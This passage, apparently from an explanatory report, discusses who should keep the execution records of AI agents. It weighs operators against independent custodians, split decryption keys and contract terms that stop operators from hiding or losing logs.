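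### Who should hold the record

For everyday mistakes by an agent, the operator can hold the record itself, because it has the files, understands the work, and usually wants to find the error. This works less well when the operator benefits from the error. If the company in the invented case sold method B, it would have a reason to leave the crash out of the record, and its customers could reasonably doubt any log that only the company controlled.

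Some of the IETF drafts deal with this problem. *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes that an independent party hold the evidence of what an agent did. One aim of *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026) is to prevent the party under audit from forging its own trail.

An outside party can hold either the hashes or the full record. Hashes reveal later changes, but they can't recover the log if the operator deletes it or refuses to hand it over. When an agent's work could seriously harm people outside the company, or the company is selling something based on the agent's results, an independent custodian should hold a full encrypted copy. The custodian should receive it during the run, before anyone knows whether the results will be embarrassing.

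The operator shouldn't be the only one able to decrypt that copy, because it could then block an investigation. One solution is to divide the key between the custodian and an auditor, so that neither can read the record alone. The contract should state who can ask them to open it, such as a court, a regulator or an injured customer. Private data could also leak from this second copy, so the custodian needs strong security and a fixed date for deleting it.

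A custodian may hesitate to report a missing log if the operator chooses it, pays it and can replace it at any time. To make the custodian more independent, a customer or insurer could appoint it instead, or the contract could require it to report gaps directly to them.

Even an independent custodian can hold only what it receives, so the contract should specify which records the operator must send and what happens if they don't arrive. Hu and colleagues argue that a company shouldn't be able to escape responsibility by keeping poor documentation. The contract could, for example, require the operator to pay for repeating any work whose record is missing.
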